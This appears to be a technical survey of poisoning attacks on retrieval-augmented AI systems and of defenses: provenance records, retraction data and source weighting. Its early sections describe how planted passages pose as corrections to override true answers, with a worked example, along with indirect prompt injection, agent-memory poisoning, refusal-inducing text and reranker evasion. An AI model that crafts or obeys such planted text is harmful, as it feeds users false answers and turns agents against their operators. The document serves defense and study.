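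Better ranking does not explain the difference, and the planted passages' claims about the genuine evidence seem to have mattered more than their position in the search results. A planted passage came first for 90% of questions under PoisonedRAG and for only 47% under ToxicRAG. These figures are rough because they include passages meant for other questions. With both, at least one planted passage nearly always reached the model.

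### Planted text that poses as a correction

When only one passage is planted, the model's input will usually contain the true answer as well. The more successful attacks include a reason to disregard that answer. The ranges below cover the four models Lu and colleagues tested.

| What the planted passage does | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the false answer (PoisonedRAG) | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
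| Calls the true answer outdated, in a fixed template (CorruptRAG-AS) | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| Does the same in freer wording (CorruptRAG-AK) | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| Gives invented evidence backed by a sign of authority (AuthChain) | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| Describes an update, with invented events and authorities (ToxicRAG) | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

Each figure comes from one run. The attacks may have been tested on different samples of questions, and the planted passages differed in length, so the gaps between the last three rows may not be meaningful. The gap between a bare false statement and a false update is much larger.

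Lu and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. The answer is Greg Wise. The planted passage says that earlier cast lists name Wise, but claims that newly catalogued contracts revealed a mistake and that film archives now credit Hugh Grant. Genuine passages that name Wise then fit the false story, because it already says that older sources name him. Even if the system retrieves four of them, counting the sources on each side won't help a model that accepts the story.

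A system that corrects itself is especially vulnerable to planted documents, because it has to prefer a correction to the text it corrects. Dates and correction labels helped models choose the right wording in Gracia's test on EU law, but an attacker can forge both. The system should therefore take them from a record that the document's author cannot edit, such as the publisher's site or a retraction database.

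A passage doesn't deserve more trust because it names institutions. Lu and colleagues varied the number of invented authorities from 5 to 25 and saw little change in how often the attack succeeded. If a passage claims that several archives have changed their records, the system can check the archives' own pages. Until it finds the change there, it should treat the claim as unconfirmed and keep the existing answer.

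A forged correction could lead a system to drop a sound source, so it matters who is allowed to trigger a withdrawal. Ignoring all corrections would be no safer, because real ones would then have no effect.

### What attackers want

Most poisoning attacks are meant to produce a false answer to a particular question, but some are meant to bias answers instead. Xu and colleagues describe two attacks, FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG, that shift the stance of answers on a topic. These attacks are hard to catch by checking facts, because a selection of true statements can slant an answer as effectively as a false one. Tran and colleagues describe an attack that plants biased documents and then adds more based on the system's biased answers, so each round gives the system more biased material to retrieve.

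Other attacks, such as Blocker and MutedRAG, plant text that leads a model to refuse questions it could have answered. The operator may see nothing wrong, because a refusal looks like appropriate caution from a system that has lost its sources. A sudden run of refusals on one subject is therefore worth investigating.

In an attack with a hidden trigger, the planted passage appears in the results only when a question contains a word or theme that the attacker chose. A builder could therefore run thousands of ordinary test questions without finding the problem. Tran and colleagues note that two prominent attacks of this type, Phantom and AgentPoison, assume that the attacker knows the internals of both the retriever and the model. This is a strong assumption for a closed commercial product, but less so for a system built from public components.

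A planted passage can also contain instructions to the model instead of false facts, a technique called indirect prompt injection. In Zou and colleagues' tests, planted instructions succeeded on 62% to 93% of questions. However, instructions look less like ordinary reference material than false facts do, and in a later test, described below, a reranker stopped nearly all of them.

The attacker doesn't always need to know the question in advance. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 31 of 64 attack papers go beyond a fixed list of targets, although some of these aim to extract private data rather than change answers. In one method, the attacker groups many likely questions and writes a small set of passages to cover them all. Its success depends on how well the attacker guesses what people will ask.

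### Where planted text gets in

The open web is the easiest place to plant text, since anyone can publish a page. If a system searches the web, the search engine provides some protection, because it must find the page and rank it well before the system can use it. A system that copies web pages into its own corpus is protected only by the checks its builder added.

Editors of a shared wiki remove false changes, but they need time to notice them. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. If a system copies a page before an editor repairs it, the false version stays in the corpus until the next update. The same problem occurs when a system copies a paper before its retraction.

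Company systems often draw on files that staff or customers upload, so an insider can add a false document. A private collection may hold few other documents on a given question, which makes the system more likely to retrieve the false one. Attackers can also hide text in a file for the loading software to extract. Xu and colleagues name a toolkit for this, along with attacks on graphs of facts, on images and on the documentation that coding assistants read. Reviewers should check the text the system extracted from an upload, since it may differ from what appears on the page.

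Planted text can persist longer when it is stored in an agent's long-term memory. Xu and colleagues list three attacks, AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA, that plant records in memory and so affect what the agent later retrieves, plans or does. These records can therefore cause wrong actions, such as a payment to the wrong account, as well as wrong answers.

An attacker may not need access to an agent's memory store, because the agent can save a post it has read to long-term memory during routine note-taking, as in the study of background runs described earlier.

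An agent's memory also makes both conditions easier to meet. It is far smaller than the web, so a planted record competes with few others to be retrieved for a given question. And once the agent has rewritten a stranger's claim as its own note, the wording no longer shows where the claim came from.

### Cases outside the laboratory

The best-studied case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. A text in the AI Incident Database cites an estimate by the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The group also warned that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots more than human readers.

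How well this works is in dispute. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. A peer-reviewed audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate a month later. Its researchers ran 13 prompts repeatedly on ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from two countries and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda site to support a false claim. The researchers fault NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, not publishing all of them, and grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

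The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. All 34 citations came in reply to narrow prompts: 14 to prompts taken from NewsGuard and 20 to prompts that closely matched Pravda stories about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The audit attributes the citations to data voids, meaning subjects on which reputable sources have published little, and finds little evidence of deliberate manipulation.

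A data void is a question with fewer than *k* good passages to answer it, where *k* is the number of passages the system retrieves. Almost any page on the subject will therefore be retrieved, whatever its publisher intended. An attacker can also look for voids or create them. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may already be targeting them. A system could reduce the risk by counting the independent sources it finds and warning the user when there are very few.

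The audit also shows that chatbots can handle a bad source poorly without endorsing it. Of the 30 answers that cited a Pravda site without using it to support a false claim, only one flagged the site as a source of disinformation. About a third presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports". The audit covers only English prompts on a single day in April 2025, so its percentages are weak evidence about today's chatbots or other languages.

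Bixonimania, the invented eye disease, took much less effort than the Pravda network, and its inventors did little to hide the hoax. The lead author's name, for example, translates as "lying loser". Smithsonian magazine reports that some of the chatbot answers about the disease were responses to questions that mentioned discolored eyelids but did not name it. This is more worrying than a chatbot repeating a name the user has just typed, because a patient with real symptoms could get the same answer.

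*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that the peer-reviewed paper that cited the hoax appeared in the journal *Cureus*, which later retracted it. Until the retraction, a system that trusted peer-reviewed articles and distrusted preprints would have admitted the false information through that paper.

The case does not establish how often planting false documents works, because the published accounts give examples of answers but no success rate. A false claim about a real disease such as glaucoma might also succeed less often, because it would have to compete with thousands of good papers.

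### How far laboratory success rates carry over

A large corpus gives little protection by itself, as the tests on millions of texts showed, but a very small one can make an attack look more effective than it is. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed 100 planted passages alongside only 115 to 127 genuine ones, so nearly half of the corpus was false. For HotpotQA, the planted share was a third. Their MS-MARCO corpus had 9,139 genuine passages and about 1% planted text. ToxicRAG's success rate there was 61% to 63%, which is a better guide to a real system than the 91% from the smallest corpus. When they enlarged the HotpotQA corpus to as many as 100,000 passages, ToxicRAG's success varied less with size than that of the simpler CorruptRAG attack.

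A reranker makes a larger difference. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, trained one on ordinary questions and passages, with no examples of attacks. They also added the user's question to every candidate passage, which removed the advantage of planted passages that already contained it. On Natural Questions, with five planted passages per question, the results for a small Llama model were as follows:

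| Attack | Success without reranker | Success with reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 85.0% | 27.2% |
| PoisonedRAG | 72.6% | 34.8% |

Yang and colleagues then designed an attack to get past rerankers. It succeeded 63.0% of the time when the attacker had no access to the reranker and 72.2% when the attacker could tune the text against it. With a single planted passage, the tuned version succeeded 58.6% of the time on Natural Questions and 31.6% on MS-MARCO. Keeping the choice of reranker secret would not help much, because on HotpotQA, text tuned against one reranker succeeded 65.8% of the time against another, compared with 72.8% against the original.

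A reranker is still worth using, because it also improved accuracy when there was no attack. But the attacks in the table were not designed to get past one, so the results overstate how well it works. A test of any other defense will do the same if it uses only old poisoned passages.

It is harder to say how current models would do. In Zou and colleagues' tests, attacks on GPT-4 succeeded 92% to 97% of the time, about as often as attacks on much smaller models, but it too was given almost nothing except planted text. The main results in the two 2026 studies come from models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind the leading assistants. The systems also performed poorly even without an attack. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the Llama model answered only 33.4% of Natural Questions correctly before any attack and without a reranker.

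A stronger model has learned more facts and can detect when a passage contradicts them, so the published rates probably overstate the danger for famous facts such as who runs OpenAI. This protection is weakest for recent events, specialist subjects and private company data, because the model may have nothing to compare the passage with. Those are also the main reasons for using RAG.

How researchers count successes adds some uncertainty to the reported rates. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the output, even if the model then rejected it. When people graded GPT-4's answers instead, success on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%, so the counting method accounts for only a small part of the rate. Lu and colleagues used the same model to write their planted passages and to judge the answers, which could introduce other errors.

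In all three studies the researchers planted the passages in the corpus themselves. This is a fair model of an insider or a malicious upload, but it leaves out the work of getting a new page into a search engine's top results. The published rates are therefore probably too high for a system that searches the open web, except on subjects that hardly anyone else has written about.

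## Recording where a document came from and whether it still stands

A RAG system can't tell from a document's text alone where the document came from or whether it still stands, so it needs its own record of every document. A planted page can carry a forged date and a false correction label, and a retracted paper may carry no sign of its retraction. Xu and colleagues say secure RAG needs provenance and admission checks, among other controls, because training the model to behave well does not keep false text out of the corpus.

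### The intake record

When a document is added, the system first records a stable identifier. For a journal article this is the DOI, a permanent number that the publisher registers, along with the PubMed number if there is one. Many web pages and company files have neither, so the system also needs its own internal number. DOIs and PubMed numbers are useful for looking up papers, but they don't match texts one to one. Thornhill found 119 retracted papers listed under two or three identifiers, and a publisher sometimes replaces a flawed paper under the same DOI. One internal record should therefore hold all of a paper's identifiers and list each version separately.

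The system then computes a hash, a short string that a standard function such as SHA-256 derives from a file. Changing one character changes the hash, and two different files practically never share one. The system should hash both the original file and the text it extracted, since the two can differ, and store the hashes with the version. If a later download has a different hash, somebody has changed the file, perhaps to add a retraction watermark or make an unannounced correction. (Some sites stamp every download with the date, so the hash of the extracted text, without the stamp, gives fewer false alarms.)

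Next, the system links the document to a source that the system itself has authenticated. For an article, it looks up the DOI in the registry, follows the link to the publisher's site over an encrypted connection, and compares the title, authors and text with its own copy. This comparison is necessary because anyone can paste a genuine DOI onto a fake paper. For a company file, the source is the logged-in account that uploaded it. For a note in an agent's memory, the source is the task that produced the note and the documents the agent had read.

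The record also needs the publication date, the download date and how the document arrived, such as through a publisher's feed, a web crawl or an upload. If a planted page came from a web crawl, the operator can then find everything else that arrived in the same crawl.

Finally, the system looks up the document's current status. Tesseract Academy's *Science has no Shepard's* (2026), a self-published comparison of retraction registers, recommends storing status as a dated claim by a named register, in the register's own words. An entry might read "Retraction Watch, 3 December 2026: no notice found". The system can then keep conflicting entries from two registers without one overwriting the other. "No notice found" and "not checked" need separate values, or a failed lookup will look like a search that found no notice.

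### Fields an attacker can write

| Field | Where the system should get it | Can the document's author forge it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal number, download time, route | Its own log | No |
| Hash | Its own calculation | No, though the author chooses the content |
| Web address | Its own connection | No, but anyone can register a convincing domain |
| DOI or PubMed number | The file, then a check against the registry | Yes, until the check |
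| Title, authors, affiliations | The registry | Yes, in the file |
| Publication and revision dates | The registry or the publisher's site | Yes, in the file or on the author's own page |
| "Corrected" or "official" label | A status feed | Yes |
| Reference list | The cited works themselves | Yes |

Registry data is safer than the file, but it can still be wrong. Retraction Watch has reason codes for forged authors, forged affiliations and rogue editors, all of which have got past journals. Publishers supply their own metadata to Crossref, and the checks on it are loose. Tesseract Academy found 34 values in a status field that should allow only 12, including two misspellings of "retraction" and the test entry "this_is_some_update_23". Only 365 of 475,593 records had an invalid value. But even a valid entry shows only who registered a document and what they entered.

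These details matter because models follow labels. In Gracia's test on EU law, the four larger models were right 99% to 100% of the time with dates and labels. Without dates and labels, they picked whichever passage came second in 82% to 95% of cases. The smallest model chose correctly only 65% of the time even with labels, so a builder using a small model shouldn't rely on them. The test was also easy, because the label stated which text was the correction. The system should write its own labels outside the passage and treat any label inside it as ordinary text.

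### The Retraction Watch data

Crossref's documentation page *Retraction Watch* describes two ways to get the data. A builder can download the whole database as a spreadsheet file, which Retraction Watch updates every working day, or query Crossref's programming interface for single papers. With a local copy, a system can quickly check every source each time a user asks a question. The copy needs refreshing daily, because the database grew from 72,146 records on 8 September 2026 to 73,519 on 30 October, or about 26 a day. A copy refreshed monthly could be missing nearly 800 records.

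The file contains four types of record. Thornhill counted them in the September export:

| Record type | Records | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction | 66,764 | Nobody should rely on the paper |
| Expression of concern | 3,713 | An editor has drawn attention to possible problems |
| Correction | 1,509 | The publisher has fixed a flaw and the rest stands |
| Reinstatement | 160 | A replacement now stands under the original DOI |

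A builder who treats every row as a retraction will mislabel 2,471 DOIs that have never had a retraction. The most cited is a 2020 *Eurosurveillance* paper that set out a test protocol for Covid-19. The journal corrected it but never retracted it, so a system that made this mistake would hide a standard reference from anyone asking how the test works.

The system also needs the version history to handle reinstatements. Retraction Watch added "reinstatement" as a type of notice in 2022 so that other software would not tag a replacement paper as retracted. In these cases, the same DOI covers both the bad text and the good one. If the system downloaded its copy before the replacement, it still has the bad text, and only the stored hash and download date can show this.

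Crossref says the data on corrections and expressions of concern are less complete than the data on retractions, so finding neither is weak evidence that a paper has no known problems. The file records missing identifiers inconsistently. A missing DOI may be blank, "unavailable" or "Unavailable", and a missing PubMed number may be blank or 0. Software that reads 0 as a real number could match every document without a PubMed number to the same retraction.

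In the example Crossref gives for its programming interface, the field that indicates a retraction is in the record of the retraction notice and points to the DOI of the retracted paper. A careless builder could therefore mark the notice as retracted instead of the paper. Tesseract Academy found that OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work, flags 94.5% of retraction notices as retracted papers. OpenAlex failed to flag only 22 of the 20,779 retracted papers that Tesseract Academy looked up. But a system that filtered on OpenAlex's flag alone would also lose those notices, which it should cite when a user asks what happened to a paper.

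### PubMed flags and the NISO recommendations

The US National Library of Medicine, which runs the PubMed index of medical papers, labels a retracted paper "Retracted Publication" and the notice announcing the retraction "Retraction Notice", and links the two. However, since 2016 it has treated partial retractions as ordinary corrections, and it no longer puts the retraction banner on those papers. A system that checks only for the banner will miss a paper with one retracted experiment, so it should also read the linked correction notices.

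Publishers have had common instructions since NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), from the US National Information Standards Organization. A publisher should put "RETRACTED:" before the title, watermark the PDF, and link the paper and the notice to each other. The colon helps software distinguish the label from an ordinary title, since a dental paper's title might begin "Retracted Teeth". The prefix is also a useful second check when a paper's status is recorded incorrectly. Tesseract Academy examined one paper whose status was misspelled in Crossref's data, so a search for retractions would miss it, but its title began with "RETRACTED".

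The recommendations are voluntary, and the prefix covers only retractions. Publishers don't generally change the title or watermark the PDF of a paper under an expression of concern, so the system has to get that notice from a feed or the publisher's page. An expression of concern may lead to a retraction or a correction, turn out to be mistaken, or stay in place permanently. The system should keep the full history of notices and act on the latest. NISO warns that legal restrictions can prevent a publisher from stating that misconduct occurred, so a missing misconduct tag doesn't mean there was no misconduct.

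### When registers disagree or find no match

No single register of retractions is complete. Tesseract Academy compared the Retraction Watch data with the notices that publishers register with Crossref. Of the 80,705 DOIs listed as retracted in at least one of these sources, 58,449 (72.4%) appeared in both, 20,458 only in the publishers' notices and 1,798 only in Retraction Watch. *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing* compared 11 databases, counting only papers that each database covers, and also found low agreement.

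Retraction flags can also disappear. The materials for *Assessing the agreement in retraction indexing across 4 multidisciplinary sources* include a list of DOIs that Crossref marked as retracted in April 2023 but no longer marked in July 2024. Some of these changes may correct earlier mistakes. The system should keep the old entry and ask a person to check the change, because overwriting the entry would readmit the paper without anyone noticing.

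A system that acted only on DOIs in both of Tesseract Academy's lists would ignore more than a quarter of the listed DOIs. It makes more sense to act on a DOI that appears in either list, after removing notices and records that aren't retractions. This will wrongly exclude some sound papers, but an operator can reverse that mistake if the system logs the exclusion and tells the user about it, whereas nobody would have a reason to look for a missed retraction.

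Even a correct retraction list doesn't help if the system can't match it to its own documents. Mohasel Arjomandi, in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, tried to match 62,735 retracted papers to a large open citation graph by DOI and PubMed number. Only 83.3% matched, leaving out more than 10,000 papers. Of the retracted papers with a PubMed number, 88.8% also carried PubMed's retraction flag. Both gaps are partly due to timing, since the citation graph dated from January 2024 and the retraction list from October 2026, and the copy of PubMed was probably some months older than the list. A builder may face similar gaps when combining sources of different ages, as most systems do.

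In a sample of 300 papers matched by DOI, the titles agreed in all 292 cases where both sources gave one. Most of the risk therefore lies in papers that fail to match, and a search by title and year can recover some of those. When Gracia used this method, 145 of 150 sampled matches were right, and most of the errors pointed to another publication of the same work. Retraction Watch warns that pasted titles can fail to match because of hidden characters around hyphens and parentheses, so the software should strip punctuation first. A match by title alone is good enough for a warning, but somebody should confirm it before the system excludes the paper.

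### A policy by status and reason

Once the system has a document's status, it needs a rule for handling the document. The policy below separates ordinary questions, where the document would serve as evidence, from questions about the document itself or the history of a subject.

| Status and reason | Ordinary question | Historical question |
|---|---|---|
| Retracted for fabrication, manipulation, a hoax or a paper mill | Exclude, and review the authors' other papers | Show with the notice |
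| Retracted for error or unreliable results, or with no reason given | Exclude | Show with the notice |
| Retracted for plagiarism or duplicate publication | Exclude, and use the original instead | Show with the notice |
| Retracted only over copyright or ownership | Show with a warning, if the operator may lawfully use the text | Same |
| Retracted because a review or guideline is out of date | Exclude, and look for a newer version | Show with its dates |
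| Replaced or reinstated | Use the new text and exclude the old | Show both, with labels |
| Partly retracted | Exclude the affected part and show the rest with a warning | Show with the notice |
| Expression of concern | Show with a warning, never as the only support | Show with the notice |
| Corrected | Use the corrected text | Show both, with labels |
| Removed by the publisher | Exclude | Show the notice only |
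| No notice found | Use, subject to the usual weighing | Same |

A system should check the record type before the reason, because Retraction Watch uses the same list of reasons for every type. It should still treat a correction listed under "Error in Data" as a correction. Most entries give several reasons, and the system should apply the strictest treatment that any of them calls for. It should treat a copyright dispute leniently only when no other kind of reason is listed. Retraction Watch has a code, "Euphemisms for Misconduct", for notices that don't mention misconduct somebody has explicitly stated elsewhere.

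The reason codes also change. In February 2025, for example, "Randomly Generated Content" became "Computer-Aided Content or Computer-Generated Content". A builder should keep the code mapping under version control and treat any retraction with an unfamiliar code as a reason to exclude the document.

### Should exclusion be the default?

Excluding retracted papers is the safer choice if warnings tend to get lost on the way to the answer, because text the model never receives can't influence what it writes. *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, a blog post by aarontay, reports that warnings often do get lost. In its tests, several tools summarized a retracted paper without mentioning the retraction. The post recommends filtering out retracted work by default, as the commercial tool Scopus AI appears to do, with an optional mode that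 shows it under a clear flag.

However, if a silent filter wrongly excludes the Covid test protocol, the user has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. A knowledgeable user can see a wrong warning and object to it. Exclusion also works badly when the user already knows the paper. A doctor who asks about a particular trial and gets no result may assume that the corpus is incomplete and go on trusting a printed copy. And not every retraction means that the findings are false. Among the retracted papers that Gracia matched to a training collection, the notices cited plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%.

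These objections are mostly to excluding a paper without telling the user, and a system can avoid that. It can withhold the paper's text from the model but keep the title, status and notice searchable. If the paper would have been among the top results, the answer can include a line such as "One matching study was left out because the journal retracted it in 2021". Ordinary software should add that line, since a model might omit it. The doctor then learns about the retraction, and someone who spots a mistake can report it.

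Answering historical questions still requires the retracted text, for example when a student asks what Wakefield's paper claimed. If the model decides which questions are historical, it might classify an ordinary medical question that way and answer it from the retracted text. Providing the text only when the user names the paper or chooses a historical mode is safer. The software should include the retraction notice in the prompt with the passage and put the word "retracted" in every citation of the paper.

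This policy is somewhat inconvenient and may occasionally exclude a sound finding from a paper with a messy publication history. That tradeoff seems fair for medical or legal questions, but a historian of science might reasonably choose warnings as the default.

### Uploaded files

A user may upload a PDF that was saved before the paper was retracted. The chatbots that aarontay tried gave no warning even when they summarized a PDF with "RETRACTED" across the page. The system should extract the DOI, check whether the paper has been retracted, and, if it has, warn the user before summarizing it. It should also look for the stamp in both the extracted text and an image of the page, because the extraction software may miss a watermark.

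The DOI in an upload could belong to a different paper, so the system has to compare the registered title and authors with those in the file. If they match, it should also compare the text with the publisher's copy, if available, since a forger can keep the title page and change the results. If the system can't identify the file, it should label it as an unverified upload and confine it to that user's session, so that it can't be used as evidence in answers to other users.

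### Preprints and other copies

A retracted article may also exist as a preprint, an accepted manuscript on a university site or a copy on the author's homepage, each with its own address and perhaps its own DOI. NISO advises publishers to consider telling preprint servers about a retraction, but notes that publishers may not know where all the copies are. The copy in a retrieval system may therefore carry no retraction notice.

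A retrieval system should group the versions of a work under one internal record, using the links between preprint and article that publishers include in their metadata. Where there is no link, similar titles, author lists and text can suggest that two documents are versions of the same work. A retraction should apply to every version until somebody has checked the reason. A preprint of a fabricated trial is as worthless as the journal article, but if the journal retracted the article because it had printed the wrong version, the preprint may still be reliable.

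### Web pages and official texts

Most web pages have no retraction system. Their owners edit or delete them without notice, and a "last updated" line doesn't prove when a page changed. The operator has to keep its own status register, with the date of each check, any change in the page's hash, and any decision to distrust the page, including who made it and why. When a page changes, the system should store the new version and compare it with the old one, because the change may be a correction. If a page disappears, nobody can check it, so the system should stop using it as the only support for a claim. Each status should expire after a set period, perhaps a day for news and several months for a reference page.

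Some official texts have usable correction feeds. EUR-Lex, the EU's law site, links acts to versions that include later corrections, and the RFC Editor, which publishes internet standards, offers its list of errors in machine-readable form. Copies often lose these links. Gracia could test 2,082 passages in a public collection of EU law that the EU had officially corrected, and 1,989 (95.5%) still had the original error. In the French text of one directive, the minimum period for keeping records was still one year instead of two, and the publisher's signature on such a text would still be valid.

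### What signed provenance proves

To sign a document, a publisher computes its hash and combines the hash with a secret key to produce a signature. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check the document against the signature. If the check succeeds, the document has not changed since it was signed, and the signer had the publisher's secret key. Checking signatures defeats an attacker who alters a genuine paper on its way to the corpus or puts a publisher's name on a fake.

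A trusted timestamp proves that a file existed no later than a certain time. Gracia timestamped the study's plans by recording their hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to alter afterwards. For three parts of the study, the timestamps were 5 to 22 minutes later than the first results, so they could not prove that the plans were written before the results. Gracia acknowledges that readers have only the study's own logs as evidence that the plans came first.

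Neither a signature nor a timestamp is evidence that a document's content is true. A signature on the *Cureus* paper that cited bixonimania would have confirmed that the journal had published exactly that text, including the false citation. It would also have stayed valid after the retraction, because the file had not changed, so a system has to check a document's status separately. Signing keys can also be stolen, and a dishonest publisher can sign false content.

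A missing signature is weak evidence against a document, since many sound papers have none. Signatures are mainly useful for showing which source is responsible for a document. If the Pravda network signed its articles, they would be no more accurate, but an operator who distrusted the network could use the signatures to find every copy, including those on other sites.

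## Deciding how much weight a source gets

Most documents in a corpus have no retraction or other notice against them, but some are right far more often than others. After checking where a document came from and whether it has been withdrawn, a system has to determine how much the document should change an answer. Probability theory gives a rule for this.

### The weight of one source

Suppose a source tracks the truth about a claim with probability *r*, so that it asserts the claim if it is true and not if it is false. Otherwise the source asserts the claim with probability *a*, whatever the truth. If the claim is true, the chance of an assertion is *r* + (1 − *r*)*a*. If it is false, the chance is (1 − *r*)*a*. By Bayes' rule, the assertion multiplies the odds that the claim is true by the ratio of the two:

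$$\frac{r + (1-r)a}{(1-r)a}$$

(Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 10% means odds of 1 to 9.)

With *a* = 0.5, the factor is 9 for *r* = 0.8, 1.5 for *r* = 0.2 and 1 for *r* = 0. A worthless source therefore leaves the odds unchanged rather than lowering them. When a journal retracts a fabricated trial, the system replaces the trial's factor with 1 and keeps the factors of the other evidence. A source counts against what it asserts only if it is wrong more often than a guess would be, and an attacker can avoid that by mixing false statements with true ones.

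The factor also depends on *a*. If a company would have praised its own drug almost regardless of the results, *a* might be 0.9, and the factor for *r* = 0.8 falls from 9 to 5.4. A careless source is unlikely to state a particular dose by chance, so *a* is low for that kind of detail and the factor is high. Precise details don't add weight to planted text, because the attacker chose the claim in advance, so *a* is close to 1 and *r* is close to 0.

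If the source instead denies the claim when asked, the same reasoning gives a factor of 1/9 for *r* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.5. A document that doesn't mention the claim is usually about something else, so the system should leave the odds unchanged.

### Copies and independent sources

Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 10%, and three independent sources with *r* = 0.8 assert it. The odds rise from 1/9 to 1/9 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 81, or a probability of about 98.8%. If two of the three copied the first, only one factor of 9 applies and the probability is 50%, but a system that mistakes the copies for independent sources will still calculate 98.8%.

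Whether sources are independent also matters when one fails. If one of three independent sources turns out to be worthless, the claim still has a probability of 90%, but if all three are copies of one original and that original turns out to be worthless, the probability drops back to 10%.

Two sources are independent if their errors are unrelated, but sources with different authors and publishers can still share errors. Two newspapers may have rewritten the same press release, for example, and two of the four influential papers in Greenberg's case probably reported mostly the same data.

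Many sources, such as two experiments from one laboratory, are neither fully independent nor plain copies of each other. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the exact weight of such reports in a simulated setting. Each report was right 65% of the time, and three reports came from the same source. The table gives the combined weight of those three reports when they agree, where a weight of 2 is equivalent to two independent reports.

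| Correlation between the reports' errors | Exact weight | Simple discount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.88 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.36 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column uses a formula from *Split the Labor* (2026), which divides the weight of *m* related sources by 1 + ρ(*m* − 1), where ρ is their correlation. *Split the Labor* describes the formula as an untested approximation. Here it gives slightly too much weight in the middle of the range, but it is far better than treating the three reports as independent.

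Builders often just tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested that instruction on four models in 2,976 simulated cases. When a source's three reports erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers moved further from the correct probability because they discarded real evidence. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction made answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies. It makes more sense to merge copies before the model reads them and to give partial weight to related work that adds something new.

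### Finding copies through shared mistakes

The provenance record reveals some copying, for instance when two files have the same hash or one paper cites the other, but much copying leaves no such trace. Researchers in a field called truth discovery have developed ways to detect such hidden copying while working out which of many conflicting sources are right, without being given the correct answers.

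*Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) gives an example with five sources that list the employers of five researchers. One source is right about everyone. Two others copied from a third, which has several errors, so a simple vote picks the wrong employer for three of the five researchers.

Shared mistakes are stronger evidence that one source copied another than shared right answers are. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so independent sources often agree on right answers but seldom make the same error. Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, each question has ten possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its entries. Under the formulas in *Data Fusion*, each right answer they share multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, while each shared wrong answer multiplies them by about 40. Each question on which they differ cuts the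 odds to a fifth of what they were.

Shared errors suggest copying, but to use this clue the system has to know which answers are wrong, which is what it is meant to determine. Dong and colleagues' method therefore starts by assuming that all sources are equally accurate. It estimates which sources copy others, reduces the votes of copiers, picks the likeliest answers, and rescores each source against them, repeating these steps until the scores settle. Copy detection has to begin in the first round. Otherwise a much-copied source wins the early votes, the method treats its errors as correct, and sharing them no longer suggests copying.

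One study compared ways of weighing sources on author lists from 877 online bookstores, checking the results against the covers of 100 books. Simple voting, which picks the list given by the most stores, was right for 71% of the books. Weighting stores by their estimated accuracy raised this to 79%, discounting copied lists instead raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. Popularity was a poor guide to accuracy, since a vote among only the ten most-copied stores was right for 58% of the books.

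A RAG system can't run this method on the five or ten passages it retrieves for one question, because they don't overlap enough. The operator would have to extract claims from the whole corpus in advance and compare sources on hundreds of them. Even then, the method can miss chains in which a third page copies from a copy, a problem *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) discusses. Someone who plants twenty pages can also make them share one false claim and differ in everything else. The arrival records described in the previous section may be the only sign that those pages have the same origin.

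### Estimating reliability from checked claims

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, brought repeated rescoring to RAG. Their system answers a set of test questions from each source separately and takes a weighted vote on each question. It then scores each source by how often it agreed with the winning answer, leaving out questions the source didn't cover. These scores become the weights for the next round. For a real question, the system consults only the few most reliable sources that cover it. In tests using misinformation the researchers had generated, this method beat plain voting and ordinary RAG.

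The method scores sources only by how well they agree with one another, so nobody has to check any facts. But if most sources on a subject repeat the same falsehood, the accurate ones get the low scores.

A slower way is to check a sample of each source's claims against independent evidence. If *s* of *n* checked claims were right, a standard estimate of the source's accuracy is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which starts every source with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. When *a* = 0.5 and the source faces as many true claims as false ones, its accuracy equals (1 + *r*)/2, and the factor in the odds rule is accuracy divided by one minus accuracy.

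| Claims checked | Right | Estimated accuracy | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50% | 1 |
| 20 | 18 | 86% | 6.3 |
| 200 | 180 | 90% | 8.6 |

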